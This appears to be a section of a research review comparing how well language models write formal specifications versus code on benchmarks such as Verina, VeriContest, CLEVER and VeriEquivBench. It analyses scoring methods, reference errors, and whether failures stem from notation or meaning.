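The loop labels each test by running a reference program to get the correct output. For the Verina results, a language model wrote that program, so the loop did not depend on a human-written answer. The model's ability to write code thus provided feedback on specifications. This also weakens the claim that models have no means of checking a specification, at least for tasks they can program. However, a mistake in the program would lead the loop to "repair" a correct specification.

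Ye and colleagues gave the models a feedback loop for writing specifications but no comparable loop for writing code, so their results do not show that feedback would close the gap between code and specification scores. Most of the code failures in the original Verina study were programs that did not compile, and Lean's error messages could help to fix these. With the same kind of feedback on both tasks, code scores might improve as much as specification scores.

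Agarwal and colleagues gave their agents Verus, sample tests, documentation and the source code of the evaluator. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the tasks right, the other leading models between 51.1% and 57.8%, and the open models between 21.5% and 25.5%. The agents often failed to specify problems that they could program correctly. Better feedback might have raised these scores, since sample tests may miss the special cases that matter, but access to a checker did not make the models equally good at using it.

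In VeriContest, models had one attempt at the code and one at the specification, with no tools for either, so a difference in feedback while they worked cannot explain the 40-point gap. This view can explain the gap only through a difference in earlier training. That is plausible because developers widely use test results to train models on code, but, like the scarcity view, it is hard to confirm while companies keep their training details private. A direct test would be to train one model on the same problems with equally informative rewards for code and specifications, then compare the two scores. Neither Re:Form nor SpecRL made that comparison.

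## The view that scoring exaggerates the gap

Benchmarks score programs and specifications by different standards. A program has to give the right output on a finite list of tests, while a specification has to be equivalent to a reference on both inputs and outputs. Part of the gap could therefore come from the scoring rather than from what the models wrote.

Code benchmarks don't check which inputs a program rejects, so half of the specification task, the precondition, has no counterpart in the code task. Programs are also easier to score because, as *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out, nobody can test a specification just by running it.

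Results from Agarwal and colleagues indicate roughly how much the stricter standard lowers scores. When they scored specifications only on tests that catch excessive strictness, which are the tests most like ordinary program tests, GPT-5.3-Codex got 77%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 82% and Claude Opus 4.6 59%. Adding tests for looseness lowered the scores by 4 to 19 points, to 58%, 78% and 51%. But leaving those tests out would not be fair either, since a specification that accepts everything would then get full marks.

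### How Verina reaches a verdict

Ye and colleagues check each of the four implications between a specification and its reference separately. A check can go through three stages:

1. **Proof.** A language model tries to prove the implication in Lean for all inputs and outputs. This rarely works. In a trial on specifications by o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, proofs settled fewer than 4% of them.
2. **Tests.** The evaluator replaces the inputs and output with values from a test. For the array task, it might take the model's postcondition, fill in [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], index 2 and the wrong output [2, 2, 4, 5], and ask Lean whether the result is false, as it should be. Lean can often answer such questions automatically.
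3. **Random search.** Some conditions still contain variables of their own after this step, such as the `i` in "for every `i`". If Lean can't settle the question, a tool tries up to 1,000 random values in search of a counterexample.

The evaluator also runs the procedure on the opposite claim and uses whichever attempt gives a definite answer. If neither does, the verdict is "unknown", and the headline score counts the specification as a failure. This happened with o4-mini's postcondition for the longest increasing subsequence, discussed earlier. More random trials would not have helped much overall. Raising the limit from 10 to 1,000 cut the undecided share by about a third, but raising it further to 2,000 made no difference.

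Ye and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests were. Whenever a proof succeeded, the test result matched it. They then inspected 20 random cases in which a specification had passed the tests but the proof had failed, and the tests were right in all 20. This is reassuring, but an error rate above 10% could still produce no errors in a sample of 20.

### What happened to o3's answers

The detailed results for o3 are the best evidence that scoring matters. The table compares the postcondition results given earlier with the results for code, as percentages of all attempts.

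| Outcome for o3 | Code | Postcondition, looseness check | Postcondition, strictness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 25.8 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Shown to be wrong | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Undecided | – | 14.9 | 17.5 |
| Passed | 72.6 | 60.2 | 57.1 |
| Passed or undecided | 72.6 | 75.1 | 74.6 |

The postconditions compiled slightly more often than the programs, and the tests refuted about 2% of each. The difference between the pass rates comes entirely from undecided cases. If all the undecided cases were correct, o3's postconditions would pass each check slightly more often than its programs pass their tests.

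A whole specification also needs a correct precondition, and the tests showed that 9.6% of o3's preconditions were too loose. If every undecided case were correct, o3's score for whole specifications would be about 55% if faulty preconditions and faulty postconditions never occurred in the same attempt, and about 75% if they overlapped as much as possible. The actual score was 52.3%, so undecided cases could account for as little as 3 points of o3's 20-point gap or for all of it.

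When a specification must pass all four checks, o3 scores only 5 points lower than it does on the hardest single check, the one for overly strict postconditions. So most of the specifications that failed any check must have failed that one.

Nobody knows how many of the undecided postconditions were right. Of those Verina could decide, about 97% passed the check for looseness and 96% the check for strictness, but the undecided ones tend to be more complicated and are probably wrong more often. They also come disproportionately from better models. The strictness check was undecided for 3% of GPT-4o mini's postconditions that compiled, compared with 29% of Claude Opus 4.0's. For o3, the undecided share of all attempts was 13.8% on the easier problems and 22.5% on the harder ones.

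*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), a newer study of specifications for C programs, found the same problem. Of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications, 41.68% fell into a leftover category that the researchers say should be interpreted cautiously. They also found that stronger models write more of these complex, inconclusive specifications. A benchmark that counts such cases as failures may therefore understate the best models' ability most.

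### How VeriContest reaches a verdict

VeriContest has no undecided category because people settle the cases that the tools cannot. To check a precondition, Xie and colleagues have GPT-5.5 try to prove in Verus that it is equivalent to the reference, with up to five rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 is also one of the models under test, but Verus checks the proofs, so GPT-5.5 cannot get its own incorrect preconditions accepted. If the proof fails, experts compare the two preconditions by hand.

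The researchers check each postcondition by converting it into a program with their tool and running that program on the positive and negative tests. Experts again take over when the conversion fails. To get wrong outputs for the negative tests, the researchers have a language model write five subtly broken versions of the reference program for each problem, and keep those that pass some but not all of the positive tests. Another tool makes smaller edits to the reference program, such as swapping an operator. The researchers fill up the set by altering correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list.

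Experts can misjudge postconditions. When two of them reviewed the 152 reference postconditions that the tool could not convert, they initially agreed on 86%. They agreed on 98.7% of the reference preconditions, which are simpler. Their judgments of the models' postconditions probably contain similar errors, but there is no obvious reason for these errors to count mostly against the models.

### Does every faulty precondition matter?

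Both benchmarks mark a specification wrong if its precondition admits inputs that the reference excludes. This fault is sometimes harmless. VeriContest's reference for finding a number in a sorted array limits the array to 100,000 elements and each value to between minus and plus one billion. A binary search only compares values, so it also works on values outside that range. A specification without the limits on values would cover more inputs, and the usual program would still satisfy it.

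Other limits do matter. If a function sums an array, large enough values will make the total too big for a machine integer. Without a limit on the values, no ordinary program could satisfy the specification, and Verus would reject any attempted proof that one did. Even in the sorted-array problem, the length needs some limit because the function returns positions as 32-bit integers, though that limit could be far higher than 100,000. LeetCode also states its limits in the problem description, so a model that leaves them out has omitted information in the prompt.

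Verina's instructions may have made this fault more common. Models are told to write a precondition that is "as permissive as possible", but the evaluator fails any precondition more permissive than the reference. Ye and colleagues presumably meant that the precondition should exclude nothing the description allows, but a model could easily take the phrase more literally. o3's preconditions were too loose six times as often as they were too strict.

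In one Verina task, a program takes two lists and finds, for each number in the first, the first larger number that comes after it in the second. The description specifies that neither list contains repeats and that every number in the first also appears in the second. o4-mini wrote the precondition `True`, which allows any input. The precondition failed because it accepted the lists [1, 1] and [1, 2], although an ordinary program would return [2, 2] for them.

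Forgiving these faults would not close the gap in VeriContest. A wrong precondition was the only fault in 19.3% of GPT-5.5's failed specifications. Accepting all of those would raise its specification score from 57% to 65%, still 32 points below its code score. Accepting them all would also be too generous, since some of the preconditions were presumably too strict or left out a condition that mattered.

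### CLEVER: proof as the standard

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a much stricter standard. A model writes a Lean specification from an English description and must then prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. Next, it writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the hidden specification. It has 600 seconds in total and can retry each step until Lean accepts the result.

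The table gives the results as percentages of the 161 problems. COPRA is an agent that uses a language model to search for proofs.

| System | Specification compiled | Specification proved equivalent | Program compiled and passed example tests | Program proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 0.6 | 68.3 | 0.6 |
| o4-mini | 82.6 | 1.2 | 83.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 87.0 | 0.6 | 65.2 | 1.9 |
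| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4 | 0.6 | 60.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o with COPRA | 76.4 | 1.9 | 68.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.7 with COPRA | 81.4 | 1.2 | 65.2 | 8.7 |

No system proved more than three specifications equivalent to the reference. Many of the others may have been correct, because a correct specification still fails if the model cannot find the proof. Thakur and colleagues worded the references so that a model could not copy a program out of them, which also makes the proofs harder. For the task of adding two integers, the reference requires that the result minus `x` minus `y` be zero. A model that writes "the result is `x + y`" has specified the same thing but still has to prove the equivalence in Lean. The addition task was the only problem that any system solved from start to finish.

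CLEVER also applies a similar standard to code. Only 0.6% to 8.7% of the programs came with a proof of correctness, although most had compiled and passed the example tests. When both tasks required proof, code led by at most 7.5 percentage points. Scores so close to zero leave little room for a gap, so this small lead doesn't show that the models were almost equally good at both tasks. Claude 3.7 with COPRA proved 14 programs correct but only 2 specifications. The equivalence proofs were also longer on average than the correctness proofs, so the specification task may have required more skill at proving.

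Newer models do much better on CLEVER, but requiring a proof of equivalence still cut the scores of all three agents that Sosso and colleagues tested by more than half.

### VeriEquivBench: scoring without a reference

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses no references. A model writes a specification and a program in Dafny, and the verifier checks whether each implies the other. Ordinary verification checks that the program satisfies the specification. To check the converse, the researchers take an arbitrary output that satisfies the specification and have Dafny try to prove that it equals the program's output.

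Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers, `a` and `b`, but its postcondition requires only a result at least as large as `a`. For 3 and 5, the postcondition allows 4, but the program returns 5. Dafny cannot prove that the two results are equal, so the specification fails. The same check would reject a correct specification for any task with several right answers, such as finding any two positions whose elements add up to a target.

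A program and a specification can also agree with each other and both be wrong. Zeng and colleagues therefore translate the specification back into English and have Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether it matches the original request.

Scores were low even without the reference. On a set of new algorithmic problems, with four attempts at each, GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching programs and specifications, at 2.65%. Many of the matching pairs solved a simplified version of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.81% of the problems in CloverBench, an older set of simple Dafny tasks, but none of the new ones.

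These figures measure more than the ability to write specifications, because a model also had to write the program and everything Dafny needed to verify it. The same problem affected the researchers' own specifications, which they had Claude Sonnet 4 draft with the aim of including everything in each problem's description. Only 7% to 8% of these passed the full check. Some of the rest were surely wrong, but others may have been correct specifications that Dafny could not verify a program against.

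### Mistakes in the references

A faulty reference can make a correct specification look wrong. While building VeriContest, Xie and colleagues found that 132 of its 1,006 specifications, or 13.1%, needed correction. They found 45 through expert review of the drafts, another 60 by running postconditions on wrong outputs, 13 by manually reviewing postconditions that a tool could not convert to executable code, and 14 by reviewing the preconditions.

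One of the corrected specifications was for a problem about making two kinds of burger from a given number of tomato and cheese slices with nothing left over. The function returns two numbers, or an empty list if there is no solution. The original postcondition required that if the function returns two numbers, a solution exists. It did not require the reverse, so a program could satisfy it by returning an empty list every time. The two reviewers disagreed about this specification at first, then changed "if" to "if and only if".

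The researchers corrected all 132, but acknowledge that other references may still be faulty. Any remaining errors in the reference postconditions should have little effect on the scores, because VeriContest marks most of the models' postconditions by running them on tests, not by comparing them with the reference. Errors in the reference preconditions matter more. Even if 13% of the references were still faulty and each had caused a correct GPT-5.5 answer to be marked wrong, fixing them would raise its score by only 13 points.

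Other benchmarks have had less thorough checks. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* notes that researchers often validate references only informally, and cites CLEVER and Verina as examples. Every VeriContest reference comes with a proof that a correct program satisfies it, whereas Ye and colleagues wrote such proofs for 46 of Verina's 189 references. Reference errors matter most in CLEVER, where a specification passes only if it matches the reference exactly.

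### How well people would do

None of these benchmarks includes human scores on the same task. A specification score of 57% is hard to interpret without knowing whether experts would get, say, 95% or 70% on their first attempt. The available evidence suggests that experts make many mistakes too, but it comes from reviews of finished work, not from a test under the models' conditions.

DafnySynthesis includes 50 expert-written programs with specifications. The CloverBench team had reported that five of these specifications (10%) were wrong. Zeng and colleagues found problems in either the specification or the code of nine more examples, bringing the total to 14 (28%). They could repair only eight of the 14.

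That total may be too high. In the example printed in the paper, a function swaps the first and last elements of an array, and the specification is marked as faulty because it doesn't require the array's length to stay the same. But an array's length can never change in Dafny, so leaving out that clause seems to be a problem only for the paper's check, not an error by the expert.

Reviewers can also miss real faults. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a Dafny specification that experts labelled "strong" but automated tests showed to be too loose. In CLEVER, annotators needed an average of 25 minutes to write a specification and another 15 to review each other's work, even though the tasks were short programming exercises. Some took more than an hour. The models in VeriContest had a single attempt, with no tools and no reviewer.

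A human baseline would help show whether specifications are hard for everyone or only for models. It would need to cover code too, because people also make mistakes when they program without running anything.

### What scoring cannot explain

Scoring errors can also favour the models. Verina's tests often pass incorrect specifications, as GPT-5.5's much lower score on Bai and colleagues' expanded tests showed. Better scoring of Verina would therefore accept some specifications that are now undecided and reject some that now pass, so the models' overall scores could rise or fall.

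Undecided cases matter a great deal in Verina, but VeriContest has none, so they cannot explain its larger gap. Most of GPT-5.5's failed specifications in VeriContest (72.3%) had syntax errors, and these would fail under any reasonable standard, just as code with syntax errors does. Even if every other rejection were a scoring mistake, GPT-5.5's specification score would be 69%, still 28 points below its code score. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same assumption gives 65%, a gap of 31 points.

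Models with similar code scores, such as Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, differ greatly in their specification scores. The scoring method does not easily explain this difference either, because the same standard applied to all of them.

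## Notation or meaning: what failed specifications get wrong

A specification can fail through an error of notation, where the verifier cannot process it, or an error of meaning, where it states the wrong condition. The scarcity view mainly predicts errors of notation, since a model that has seen little Verus or Lean will get keywords, types and library names wrong. The reasoning view predicts well-formed statements that accept or reject the wrong cases. Counting the two kinds of error is one of the few ways to test these views against each other.

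Ye and colleagues give an example of a notation error from Verina's code task. OpenAI's o4-mini had to write a program that finds the one number in a list that has no duplicate. The program used a sound method, combining all the numbers with an operation called XOR so that the duplicates cancel out. But it did not compile, because it called a function, `Int.xor`, that Lean's standard library does not have.

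The test is imperfect because each explanation can also account for some errors of the other kind. A model that has seen few strict specifications may write loose ones in valid syntax, as SpecCoder's results in Python suggest, while one that struggles to work out a condition may write a convoluted version that does not parse.

### How VeriContest's failures divide

Xie and colleagues sorted every failed specification in VeriContest into those with syntax errors and well-formed ones with a faulty precondition, a faulty postcondition or both. Syntax errors make up 72.3% of GPT-5.5's failures and 48.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

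These shares understate the difference between the two models, because GPT-5.5 failed much less often. It failed on 431 of the 1,006 problems, and about 312 of those failures (72.3%) were syntax errors. Of the remaining 694 or so well-formed specifications, 575 (83%) were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 732 problems, about 355 of them because of syntax errors. Of its roughly 651 well-formed specifications, 274 (42%) were correct.

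The same calculation works for two other models. All figures are percentages, and the first three columns are shares of all 1,006 attempts.

| Model | Correct | Well formed but wrong | Syntax error | Correct among the well formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 12 | 31 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 37 | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 41 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 99.4 | 67 (4 of 6) |

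Of the two leading models, GPT-5.5 fails mainly on notation, while Opus 4.7 makes errors of meaning slightly more often than errors of notation. If each model wrote only valid Verus, and its specifications were right as often as those that now parse, the gap between its code and specification scores would shrink from 40 points to about 15 for GPT-5.5, but only from 68 to 53 for Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.5's errors of meaning were mostly in preconditions, while Opus 4.7's were mostly in postconditions. Postconditions contain most of the difficult logic, so the reasoning view fits Opus 4.7 better than GPT-5.5.

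Qwen 3.6 is the extreme case. Only six of its specifications parsed, and four of those were correct. Its 0.4% score therefore shows that it could rarely write Verus specifications in the required form, but gives very little evidence about whether it could work out what they should require. This largely explains why Qwen 3.6 scores so far below DeepSeek V4 Flash on specifications while matching it on code.

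Qwen 3.6 could write some valid Verus. When it was given the reference specification and asked for a proof, about 450 of its answers were syntactically valid, although Verus accepted only 46 of the proofs. Its 99.4% failure rate on specifications may therefore come from a few mistakes repeated in nearly every answer. If so, a short note on syntax in the prompt might raise its score considerably.

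### What the syntax errors hide

Xie and colleagues use "syntax error" broadly, to include ordinary Rust compiler errors and missing trigger annotations. A trigger is a pattern that determines when Verus's solver applies a "for all" statement, since the solver cannot try every possible value. In the reference specification for the sorted-array problem, for example, the clause that limits the elements' size has a trigger on `nums[i]`. Removing a trigger does not change what a statement means, so some specifications in this category may have been logically correct.

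On the other hand, the specifications that parsed probably came from easier problems, since only statements with quantifiers need triggers and a longer condition has more places for a syntax error. So 83% and 42% probably overestimate how often each model would get the meaning right across all the problems.

This kind of selection is unlikely to explain the difference between the two models, because they produced similar numbers of well-formed specifications, 694 and 651. For selection to account for a twofold difference in accuracy, GPT-5.5's syntax errors would have to fall mostly on hard problems and Opus 4.7's mostly on easy ones, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

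A model can also avoid syntax errors by writing less. When Opus 4.7 wrote the specification, code and proof together, it made syntax errors on about 224 problems, fewer than the 355 when it wrote only the specification, even though a complete program offers more opportunities for such errors. Xie and colleagues take its low share of syntax errors on the combined task as a sign that it knows Verus syntax well.

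Another possibility is that the model wrote simpler specifications when it also had to prove something about them. Its nearly empty postcondition for the sorted-array problem, which had little syntax to get wrong, came from the combined task. A model that simplifies its specifications like this will make fewer errors of notation and more errors of meaning, so the balance between the two depends partly on how much its specifications express.

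### Three well-formed specifications with the wrong meaning

Ye and colleagues print several specifications by o4-mini that are valid Lean but wrong. In three of them, the error in meaning is small.

**A strict inequality.** This is the precondition discussed earlier for returning the `k` most frequent numbers in a list. o4-mini wrote two helper functions to count the distinct elements, then required:

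`k < (distinct nums).length`

The sign should be `≤`, as the test with the list [5] and `k` = 1 shows. The model handled the harder part, counting the distinct elements, but got the inequality wrong even though the description states it explicitly.

**A missing ban on leading zeros.** The task is to add two numbers stored as lists of digits in reverse order, so that [2, 1] stands for 12. o4-mini's postcondition has three clauses:

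1. The result is not empty.
2. The number that the result stands for is the sum of the two inputs.
3. Every digit is less than 10.

A test with the wrong output [2, 1, 0] exposes the omission. This list represents 012, which has the right value, so the list satisfies all three clauses. The reference specification rejects it because another clause requires the last digit in the list to be nonzero unless both inputs and the result are [0].

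**A forgotten input of zero.** o4-mini's postcondition for the smallest single-digit prime factor of `n`, also mentioned earlier, accepts a result in either of two cases:

1. The result is 0, and none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides `n`.
2. The result is the smallest of 2, 3, 5 and 7 that divides `n`.

o4-mini's specification fails on the tests with `n` = 0. Every prime divides 0, so the expected answer, 0, fails the first case, while the incorrect answer 2 satisfies the second. The reference avoids this by treating `n = 0` as a special case. o4-mini's version correctly states the usual definition of a smallest prime factor and fails only because the task treats 0 differently.

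These three errors look like oversights. None involves difficult mathematics, and one small test is enough to reveal each. Errors of meaning therefore do not automatically support the reasoning view. These three fit at least as well with the view that models lack a way to check their specifications.

o4-mini made similar slips in code. In the task of finding the next larger number in a second list, its program searched for the starting number and then for a larger one after it. If the next element was not larger, the program forgot that it had already found the starting number, and so missed the answer further on. An ordinary test with the lists [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1, 4] caught the bug.

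Ye and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common each kind of error is. Across all of o4-mini's postconditions, failures to compile (22.7% of attempts) were much more common than proven errors of meaning (about 3% on each of the two checks), though the evaluator left many other attempts undecided.

### Specifications in Python and Java

Letting models write specifications in a language they know well removes most of the difficulty of notation. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* argues that a formal specification can be an ordinary Python function instead of a formula in mathematical symbols. The function receives a program's input and output and returns whether the output is right. If unfamiliar notation were the main obstacle, models should write such functions almost as well as they write programs.

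Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, tried this with models that are now very old. They asked for postconditions as Python assertions for 164 short programming problems, and generated ten for each problem with each prompt. For each assertion, they checked whether the reference program satisfied it on all the tests and how many buggy programs it caught. A language model had written the buggy programs, a median of 55 per problem.

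When GPT-4 was asked for narrower postconditions, more of them held for the reference program, but they missed more bugs. When the prompt asked for the whole behaviour of the function, 63% held and only 35.1% caught every buggy program, so at most about a third were neither too loose nor too strict. When the prompt asked for just one aspect, 77% held but only 9.2% caught every buggy program.

One problem is to write a function that replaces single spaces in a string with underscores and each longer run of spaces with a hyphen. GPT-4 got the condition wrong when it tried to describe all of this in one assertion. Its assertion about a single aspect, that the result contains no spaces, was correct but would also accept a function that returns an empty string for every input.

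Endres and colleagues also classified 900 of the postconditions that GPT-4 wrote with the simpler prompt. Nearly half (47.4%) checked the type of the result, for example that it is an integer. Postconditions with such checks caught only 27% of the buggy programs on average. Those that required part of the result to equal another expression caught 89%, but only 17.5% of the postconditions did this. GPT-4 could write the notation for both kinds, so syntax doesn't explain why it wrote the weaker kind more often. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for simple conditions.

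Some errors came from the descriptions. One describes a function that removes duplicates from a list but doesn't specify whether to keep one copy of each repeated number. The programmer wanted to remove every copy, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. GPT-4 wrote one postcondition for each reading, and both were valid Python. More practice with a notation would not help a model determine which reading the programmer intended.

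The researchers also tested the models' postconditions in Java, where they caught 64 real bugs from the history of large projects. In one, a function that reverses the direction of a line lost numerical precision. GPT-4 exposed the bug by writing an assertion that the new direction must be the exact negative of the old one. Models could therefore already write useful assertions in a familiar language in 2023, although an assertion can be useful without describing everything a function does.

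*Beyond Postconditions* repeats the Python experiment with newer models and asks for preconditions as well. Richter and Wehrheim used the same 164 problems and the same buggy programs. They searched for faults with CrossHair, which looks for inputs on which a Python assertion fails. A specification passed their first check if, within 60 seconds, CrossHair found no invalid input that the precondition accepted and no valid input on which the reference program broke the postcondition. The percentages in the table are out of all the specifications each model wrote.

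| Model | Passed the first check | Also caught every buggy program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | 81.1 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 31.4 |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 66.7 | 18.4 |

About half of the GPT-5 specifications that passed the first check accepted at least one buggy program. The specifications used ordinary Python assertions inside a template, and the problems were short exercises, so unfamiliar syntax can't explain much of this. Most of the failed specifications were probably too loose, like the postcondition for the array task that checked only length.

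The standard was demanding, since a specification failed if it missed even one of up to 233 buggy programs. Richter and Wehrheim did not ask the same models to write the programs, so their study can't show whether the gap between code and specifications was similar to VeriContest's. Still, GPT-5's 39.5% in Python is not obviously better than the scores that models from the same year got in Lean. Writing in a familiar language did not make specifications as easy as code.

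### Comparing one notation with another

VeriCodeBench appears to offer a direct comparison because its tasks cover four programming languages. Qian and colleagues found that every model's specifications covered more of the requirements in Python than in C. The table shows average coverage, in percent, when models wrote the specification directly.

| Model | C | Rust | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
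| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69 | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 59 | 70 | 83 | 93 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 45 | 67 | 65 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32 | 55 | 71 | 83 |

Python specifications in this benchmark look like ordinary function calls, such as `Ensures(Result() == x)`, which might help models write them. But they also use terms specific to the verifier Nagini, such as permissions to access a list, so they are not entirely familiar. The tasks also differ between languages, and Qian and colleagues warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison.

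The coverage score also mixes errors of notation with errors of meaning, because a specification that the evaluator cannot parse gets no credit for the requirements it affects. One Rust specification failed purely because of notation. Its postcondition referred to a list that the function changes, and Verus requires the writer to mark whether such a reference means the list before or after the change.

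Another study, *From Informal to Formal* (2025), ranks the languages differently. It compares models on writing segments of formal proofs in several languages. The models did best in ACSL, the notation that VeriCodeBench uses for C, with an average of 34.92%, followed by Dafny with 15.97%. The paper attributes this to ACSL's similarity to C and Dafny's to C# and Java. But ACSL comes first in this study and last in the other, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters at least as much as resemblance to a common language.

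Studies of linear temporal logic separate notation from meaning more cleanly, because they score each on its own. This logic describes behaviour over time, for example that every request eventually gets a response. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), adding five worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's share of syntactically valid formulas from 67.4% to 78.2%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 8.3% to 14.7%. Even with the examples, fewer than one in five valid formulas had the right meaning.

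*LTLGuard* (2026) reports a larger gain for a much smaller model, Phi-3 Mini. With syntax help and relevant examples, the share of its formulas that were valid rose from 47.1% to 92.8%, and the share that were correct rose from 24.2% to 64.2%. If the same fraction of valid formulas had been correct as before, only about 48% of all formulas would have been correct. A little over half of the 40-point gain therefore matches the improvement in notation. The rest came from getting the meaning right more often, probably because of the examples.

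The two studies use different requirements, so they do not contradict each other. In NeuroNL2LTL, GPT-4o's most common mistake was to use names for events or conditions that did not match the ones it was given. NeuroNL2LTL counts this as an error of meaning, but in Lean or Verus an unknown name would stop the specification from compiling and count as an error of notation. Whether a mistake counts as one of notation or meaning therefore depends partly on what the tool checks.

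### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies tests the same models on the same tasks in both a familiar and a rare notation. A good first comparison would use VeriContest. A model could write each specification once in Verus and once as two Python functions, one that checks whether an input is valid and one that checks whether an output is correct. The existing tests could score the postconditions in both notations, but the preconditions would need new tests with invalid inputs, because VeriContest's tests contain only valid ones.

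If notation is GPT-5.5's main problem, its score should rise from 57% in Verus to about 83% in Python. Opus 4.7 should improve less, from 27% to about 42%. A much larger rise for Opus 4.7 would mean that the effort of writing Verus had also caused its errors of meaning. If neither model improved, the specifications with syntax errors in Verus must have had errors of meaning too.

However, using Python would change more than the notation. A Verus specification can quantify over every possible list, while a Python function has to finish running and so can check only a finite number of cases. Many models would probably compute the right answer and compare it with the output, which would turn the specification task back into a programming task.

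A restricted form of Python could avoid this. In *Synthetic Programming Elicitation for Text-to-Code in Very Low-Resource Programming and Formal Languages* (2024), models write in a subset of Python, which a compiler translates into UCLID5, a rare formal language. In *LTLCodeGen* (2025), a model similarly writes ordinary code that outputs temporal logic formulas. A subset of Python with its own "for all" and "there exists", translated automatically into Verus, would let models express the same conditions without knowing Verus syntax.

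The experiment should also include code in both a familiar and a rare language, since Verina's results show that an unfamiliar language lowers code scores too. If a gap between code and specifications remained when both were written in Python, notation could not be the cause.

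## Whether a correct program already supplies a correct specification

A Lean specification can recompute the right answer and compare it with the output, as a Python one can, because Lean programs and specifications are written in the same language. In the array task, for example, a single clause, `r = s.eraseIdx! k`, could replace the postcondition's three clauses, and its right-hand side is the program itself. If a correct program already supplies a correct postcondition, it is puzzling that models write so many more correct programs than correct specifications.

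### Why the shortcut works

As before, let `P` and `Q` be the reference precondition and postcondition. Let `f` be a correct program, so `Q(x, f(x))` holds for every valid input `x`. Suppose each valid input has exactly one correct output, and take `y = f(x)` as the postcondition.

1. It is not too loose. If `x` is valid and `y = f(x)`, then `y` is the output of a correct program, so `Q(x, y)` holds.
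2. It is not too strict. If `x` is valid and `Q(x, y)` holds, then `y` and `f(x)` are both right outputs for `x`. There is only one right output, so `y = f(x)`.

For the proof, `f` has to be correct but not fast. A model could therefore use a naive program, whereas programs in VeriContest's code task must produce an answer within a second. So writing a postcondition should be no harder than writing a program on tasks with one right output.

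In Verina, however, o3's postconditions passed their checks less often than its programs passed their tests. The shortcut of writing a postcondition like `y = f(x)` should also have avoided most of the undecided verdicts, because Lean can usually check such an equation for a given test by running `f`.

### Where it fails

The second step of the proof fails when an input has several right outputs. One problem in CLEVER asks for an approximate root of a polynomial, and Thakur and colleagues accept any number at which the polynomial's value is within a millionth of zero. A postcondition that allowed only one program's exact answer would be too strict, because it would reject the other acceptable numbers. It would still not be too loose, because the first step holds even when there are several right outputs.

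Such problems are a small minority in VeriContest. When Xie and colleagues chose a smaller set for cheaper testing, they excluded every problem that needed a special program to judge the output, along with some that had other drawbacks, such as images in the description. That left 914 of the 1,006 problems, so about 91% or more can be checked by comparing the output with a single expected one.

A program also does not determine which inputs are valid. Lean assigns `s.eraseIdx! k` some value even when `k` is outside the array, so nothing in the code rules out index 5 for an array of five elements. A model has to get the precondition from the description. Using the program as the specification would therefore not have helped with the VeriContest specifications in which GPT-5.5 got only the precondition wrong.

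Verus adds another obstacle by separating code that runs from code that appears in specifications. In general, a postcondition can call only functions declared for use in specifications, and these cannot contain loops or change variables. To reuse a typical Rust program, a model would have to rewrite its loops as recursive functions, usually with Verus's unlimited integers in place of Rust's fixed-size ones. Reusing the program therefore still requires fluency in Verus, and most of GPT-5.5's failures were notation errors.

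### Why benchmarks discourage it

A specification copied from a program repeats the program's mistakes. o4-mini wrote a faulty program for finding, for each number in one list, the first larger number that follows it in a second list. Given [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1, 4], the program returns [4, −1, −1] instead of [4, 4, 4]. A postcondition copied from that program would accept the wrong answer and reject the right one, and the program would still verify. The proof would be trivial, since it would only have to show that `f(x) = f(x)`.

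Each of the three benchmarks has some rule or instruction against this:

- **Verina.** The prompt asks for a specification that "constrains the program implementation" and for a postcondition that relates input to output. It does not explicitly forbid copying. When a model has to produce code, specification and proof together, Ye and colleagues require the proof to use the reference specification, so a model cannot make the proof trivial by matching its specification to its code.
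- **CLEVER.** To keep programs out of the references, Thakur and colleagues wrote them as logical statements that Lean cannot evaluate. Their instructions to models do not forbid specifications that look like programs.
- **VeriContest.** The prompt says "Do not include any code or proofs." Reviewers also checked that the references did not impose a particular way of solving the problem without need.

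These rules affect what models attempt more than how benchmarks score it. Verina and VeriContest judge a postcondition mainly by which outputs it accepts, so one that recomputed the answer would usually pass. CLEVER, however, requires a model to prove its specification equivalent to the reference. If the specification is `y = f(x)`, the proof must show that `f` satisfies the reference, which is the same work as proving the program correct. On the task of adding two integers, a model used `x + y` as both specification and program, and the proofs were easy.

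### The line between program and specification

It is hard to keep programs out of specifications, even with rules against them. Ye and colleagues tried to do this in Verina, but the reference postcondition for removing every copy of a number from a list requires the result to equal `lst.filter (fun x => x ≠ target)`, which is a complete one-line program.

Even so, the proof for that task was not trivial, because the program under test used its own recursive function instead of `filter`, and o4-mini needed 24 attempts to prove that the two always agree. Two different programs for the same task can serve as a check on each other, although the proof is trivial when the specification and the code are the same program.

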